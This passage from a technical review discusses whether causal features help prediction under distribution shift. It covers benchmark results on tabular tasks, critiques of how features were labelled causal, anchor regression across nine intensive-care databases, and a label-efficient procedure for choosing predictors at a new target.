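| Hypertension | Overweight or obese people | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | Patients insured by Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

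A feature counted as causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature. The arguably causal set added features that plausibly affect the outcome, or that both affect it and are affected by it. For diabetes, the causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity and exercise were only arguably causal, because a diagnosis may change both. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal, meaning they are effects of the outcome.

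For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt tuned models including boosted decision trees, neural networks and methods designed for changing distributions. They selected models by accuracy in the training domains, as an analyst without test outcomes would have to.

### All features gave the best accuracy

In all 16 tasks, models with all features had the highest accuracy in both the training domains and the held-out domain, up to statistical error. Models with the arguably causal features did at least as well as models with only the causal ones in every task. In seven tasks, models with only the causal features predicted little more than the most common label.

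In seven tasks, accuracy also fell significantly less between domains when the model used all features than when it used only the causal features. The causal features had the smaller drop only for death in hospital, where the model predicted the most common label. The accuracy of such a model changes only with the frequency of that label, so the smaller drop is little evidence that a causal relation stayed the same.

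Five tasks had anti-causal features. Models that used only these features predicted no better than a constant guess in the training domains, and in two tasks they predicted extremely badly in the new domain. Adding the anti-causal features to the causal or arguably causal ones still improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks.

In the eight tasks with enough training domains, invariant risk minimization and four similar methods never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of six tasks. The PC algorithm, which infers causal arrows from conditional independences, found causes in four of 14 tasks, but for diabetes it selected high blood pressure, which is more plausibly an effect of the disease.

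Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of the features in each of 14 tasks. Only one task, predicting whether a student at a new school would answer a question correctly, had any subsets that beat the full set. All of these subsets left out the skill the question tested, even though it is one of the clearest causes in the study. The mix of skills differs greatly between schools, so a possible explanation is that the models had too few examples of some skills to learn how hard they are. The minimax theorems exclude this problem by assuming that the parents stay within their training range.

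### Which assumption failed?

The theorems do not rank predictors within a single domain, and each task has only one held-out domain. Nastl and Hardt agree that their results do not contradict the theory. In their simulations, the causal features gave the best accuracy only when the shift was strong.

In a direct reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) question how the original study sorted its features. They examined three tasks with especially large gaps between causal and full models: income, public health coverage and voting. Using the original study's plots, they compared how much each feature's relation to the outcome changed between domains. Many features labelled causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task, changed the most, while many labelled non-causal hardly changed. They conclude that the labels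 were wrong or that hidden confounders were present.

The plots are weaker evidence than this conclusion suggests, because in theory stability is guaranteed only given all parents together. Place of birth could relate differently to income in New England because migrants there have different occupations, even if the equation for income is the same everywhere. The original robustness checks removed one causal feature at a time, or added one feature to the arguably causal set, so they do not cover a case in which several parents are missing.

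Machlanski and colleagues also simulated an outcome

y = ax + s bᵀr + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r contains the other features, and s changes from 1 in training to −1 in one of two tests. Suppose r is independent of x, and bᵀr and the noise both have mean 0 and variance 1. The predictor with all features then has a risk of 1 if s stays at 1 and 5 if s becomes −1, while the predictor with x alone has a risk of 2 in both cases. Using all features is worse once s falls below one half. But r enters the equation for y here, so in an SCM with this equation r would cause y, and changing s would change the outcome's own mechanism. The simulation shows the damage from a reversed relation, but it is not an example of an intervention on the covariates.

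Other replies assume the labels are correct. Zuo and Wang's own explanation is that the other features stand in for unmeasured parents. They also cite an argument by Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) that many benchmarks favour ordinary training because their shifts preserve the useful non-causal correlations.

The way the domains were formed suggests a further explanation. The hypertension task splits people by body weight, which affects blood pressure. If body weight is among the covariates, selecting people by it does not change how the outcome depends on all covariates together, so the full model is the right choice, apart from the difficulty of extrapolating to heavier people. If body weight is not among the covariates, the split acts like a shift in an unmeasured cause of the outcome, and the predictor should rely more on effects of the outcome than before. Neither case gives a reason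 to predict from the parents alone. The same reasoning applies to the unemployment task, which splits people by education.

The intervention class is much less clear for regional splits. The equation for income itself may differ in New England, for instance because the same occupation pays more there. Labelled data from both regions can show that a relation changed, but identifying which equation changed also requires a causal graph.

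As a possible explanation for the full models' success, Nastl and Hardt argue that if every domain is a reweighted version of every other, the best classifier in one domain is the best in all. This is true when the weights depend only on the covariates, but not when they depend on the outcome, as in the earlier label-shift example, where the best threshold changes with the share of sick patients.

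### A case where the change is known

Nastl and Hardt describe a medical problem in which causal knowledge should help. Researchers wanted to identify pneumonia patients with a low enough risk of death to be treated at home. In the training data, patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model that learns this pattern would classify asthma patients as suitable for home treatment, where they would not get the intensive care that kept them alive.

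Here the analyst knows that the mechanism for choosing treatment will change, and needs a predictor that does not rely on the old policy. Because the data covered only hospital patients, they cannot identify the risk of treatment at home without an assumption about how it relates to the risk in hospital.

### Anchor regression in nine intensive-care databases

Londschien and colleagues studied a setting with more training domains. They combined nine intensive-care databases from the United States, Europe and China, with about 400,000 patients. They predicted circulatory failure within 8 hours, acute kidney injury within 48 hours, and the logarithms of blood lactate 4 hours ahead and blood creatinine 24 hours ahead.

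Londschien and colleagues tested on each of six core databases after training on the other five. They used the remaining three only for testing, because their patients or records differed most: a group of Chicago hospitals with sparser data, a Chinese children's hospital, and patients with suspected infections at a Chinese hospital.

The anchor was the database label, so the method penalized differences in average error between databases. Londschien and colleagues used linear anchor regression and anchor boosting, a new version that uses decision trees but has no comparable guarantee of robustness. The next table gives some of the gains over ordinary fitting, which corresponds to γ = 1. For kidney injury, the measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes how well a model detects rare events.

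| Outcome and method | Test database | Approximate gain |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, trees | Three core databases and the Chicago hospitals | 1% lower mean squared error |
| Creatinine, trees | Children's hospital | 3% lower mean squared error |
| Creatinine, linear | Salzburg, patients with infections, children's hospital | 1–3% lower mean squared error |
| Kidney injury, trees | Some of the databases | 1% larger area |
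| Kidney injury, trees | Children's hospital | 4% larger area |

To judge whether such gains matter, Londschien and colleagues asked how many patients from the new hospital an analyst would need to train an equally good local model. For several databases, matching the best anchor model for creatinine took about twice as many local patients as matching the ordinary model. At the children's hospital, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match even the anchor models, so the gain there, though the largest in percentage terms, had little practical value.

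These gains also require a suitable γ, which is hard to find without outcomes from the new hospital. Choosing γ by holding out one training database at a time usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which Londschien and colleagues consider reasonable for the core databases but too small for the three dissimilar ones. The best γ also depended on the ordinary penalty that keeps the linear model's coefficients small. When they made this penalty ten times stronger, the best γ fell by a factor of about ten, and they know of no explanation.

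### What differs between hospitals

Hospitals use different devices, follow different treatment policies and admit different patients. A new device or policy changes the equations for the covariates, while a different mix of patients may also shift hidden causes or the outcome. For example, the average logarithm of creatinine is −0.38 at the children's hospital and between 0.05 and 0.27 in the other databases.

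If all these differences were additive shifts in directions that the training databases already show, anchor regression with γ above 1 would be the minimax choice, even for shifts in the outcome. The data contradict part of this description, because such shifts leave the noise equally large in every database, whereas Londschien and colleagues found that errors differed between databases by much more than the anchor penalty changed them. The database with the largest error may therefore have patients whose outcomes are hard to predict rather than the largest shift, so the worst error across databases is a poor guide for choosing γ.

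The averages of six databases can differ in at most five directions, while the models used 100 to 200 covariates, so a new hospital's data can also easily shift in a direction absent from the training data. The gains suggest that the real shifts overlapped with those in training, but nobody can check this for a new hospital before its data arrive.

Londschien and colleagues also tried diagnosis codes as anchors. Hospitals usually assign these codes at the end of a stay, so they can depend on the outcome, which would violate the theory's assumptions. The penalty still reduced the error for some databases.

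### When outcomes from the new hospital arrive

Once the new hospital has recorded some outcomes, the best strategy depends on how many there are. With very few, using the external model unchanged works best. With more, refitting it to the local data works better. Refitting a tree model means keeping its splits and updating the predicted values at the ends of the branches, while refitting a linear model means penalizing differences between the new coefficients and the external ones. With enough local patients, a model trained only on them is best.

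For five of the six core databases, the external data were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and they stopped helping once 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. With local outcomes, the analyst can also choose γ by cross-validation at the new hospital.

### How many labels are needed to choose a predictor

A few labelled records from the target can also help an analyst choose between invariant and non-invariant predictors. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, worked out how many are needed in linear regression. The analyst has a large source sample, n labelled records from one fixed target, and a list of candidate covariate sets, each of which gives one predictor fitted to the source sample. With full causal knowledge and no hidden confounders, the list contains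 only the stable blanket and the set of all covariates, which the method always includes. Without any causal knowledge, it contains every subset of the covariates.

The goal here is a small risk in this one target, not a small worst-case risk. The procedure has three steps:

1. Fit a regression to half of the target records, and keep only the candidates whose predictions are close to it. If none are, use this regression.
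2. Combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average that predicts the other half well.
3. Drop the candidates that are far from this average, and repeat the second and third steps until the list stops changing.

Let d be the number of covariates, and let the excess risk be the risk above that of the best linear predictor in the target. With high probability, the procedure's excess risk is at most the smaller of two quantities. One is a constant times d/n, the usual rate for a regression on the target records alone, so a bad list of candidates does little harm. The other is

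ε + Δ_max + 3r,

where ε is the excess risk of the best candidate and r is an error that shrinks to zero as the source sample grows. Δ_max is the largest gap in risk between a candidate and the best one that the target records are too few to reveal. The guarantee requires bounded variables and at least on the order of d log d target records.

The procedure needs on the order of 1/Δ target records to detect a gap of Δ between two candidates. Kostin and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general, even with unlimited source data. With fewer records, every method has an excess risk of at least Δ/8 with some fixed probability in the hardest case. The standard guarantee for picking the candidate with the smallest target error requires on the order of 1/Δ² records. For a gap of 0.01, that is 10,000 records instead of 100, ignoring constants.

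### Small, medium and large shifts

Their main example is the blood-marker example with two exposures instead of one. The target adds a fixed amount t to both exposures and to the symptom, but not to the marker. The stable blanket has a risk of 0.5 for every t, and the predictor that uses all covariates has a risk of 1/3 + t²/9.

| Shift t | Risk with all covariates | Risk of the stable blanket | Gap Δ | 1/Δ |
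|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 18 |
| 1.22 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 3.11 | 0.5 | 2.61 | 0.4 |

The choice is hardest near t = 1.22, where the wrong choice between these two predictors also raises the risk least. In simulations with four target records, the procedure did worse than the stable blanket at medium shifts, generally by more when the list of candidates was longer. The gap was smaller with eight records. For large shifts, the procedure found the stable blanket even when the list contained all subsets, so finding it no longer required causal knowledge. Kostin and colleagues prove that under additive shifts in linear models without hidden confounders, the risk of non-invariant candidates typically grows with t², while that of invariant ones stays the same.

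This example allows a simpler use of the labels, though, because the shift changes the full predictor's error by the same amount, t/3, in every record. Subtracting the average error of n target records gives a risk of 1/3 + 1/(3n) for any t. With only four records the risk is 0.42, lower than that of the stable blanket. The correction would not work if the shift varied from record to record.

Kostin and colleagues also tested the procedure on the light tunnel and on gene activity in single cells. In the light tunnel, the candidates were sets that had passed a test of invariance across three training environments. In the gene data, no set passed such a test, probably because of hidden confounding, so they used all 512 subsets of nine genes. Any gain on the gene data comes from using target labels to combine many predictors, not from causal knowledge.

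The bound also helps explain the intensive-care results. A regression on local data outperforms the best external candidate once n exceeds roughly d/ε. The less a new hospital resembles the others, the larger ε is and the fewer local records are needed, as at the children's hospital. The comparison is only qualitative, because the theory assumes independent records, while each intensive-care patient contributes many related ones.
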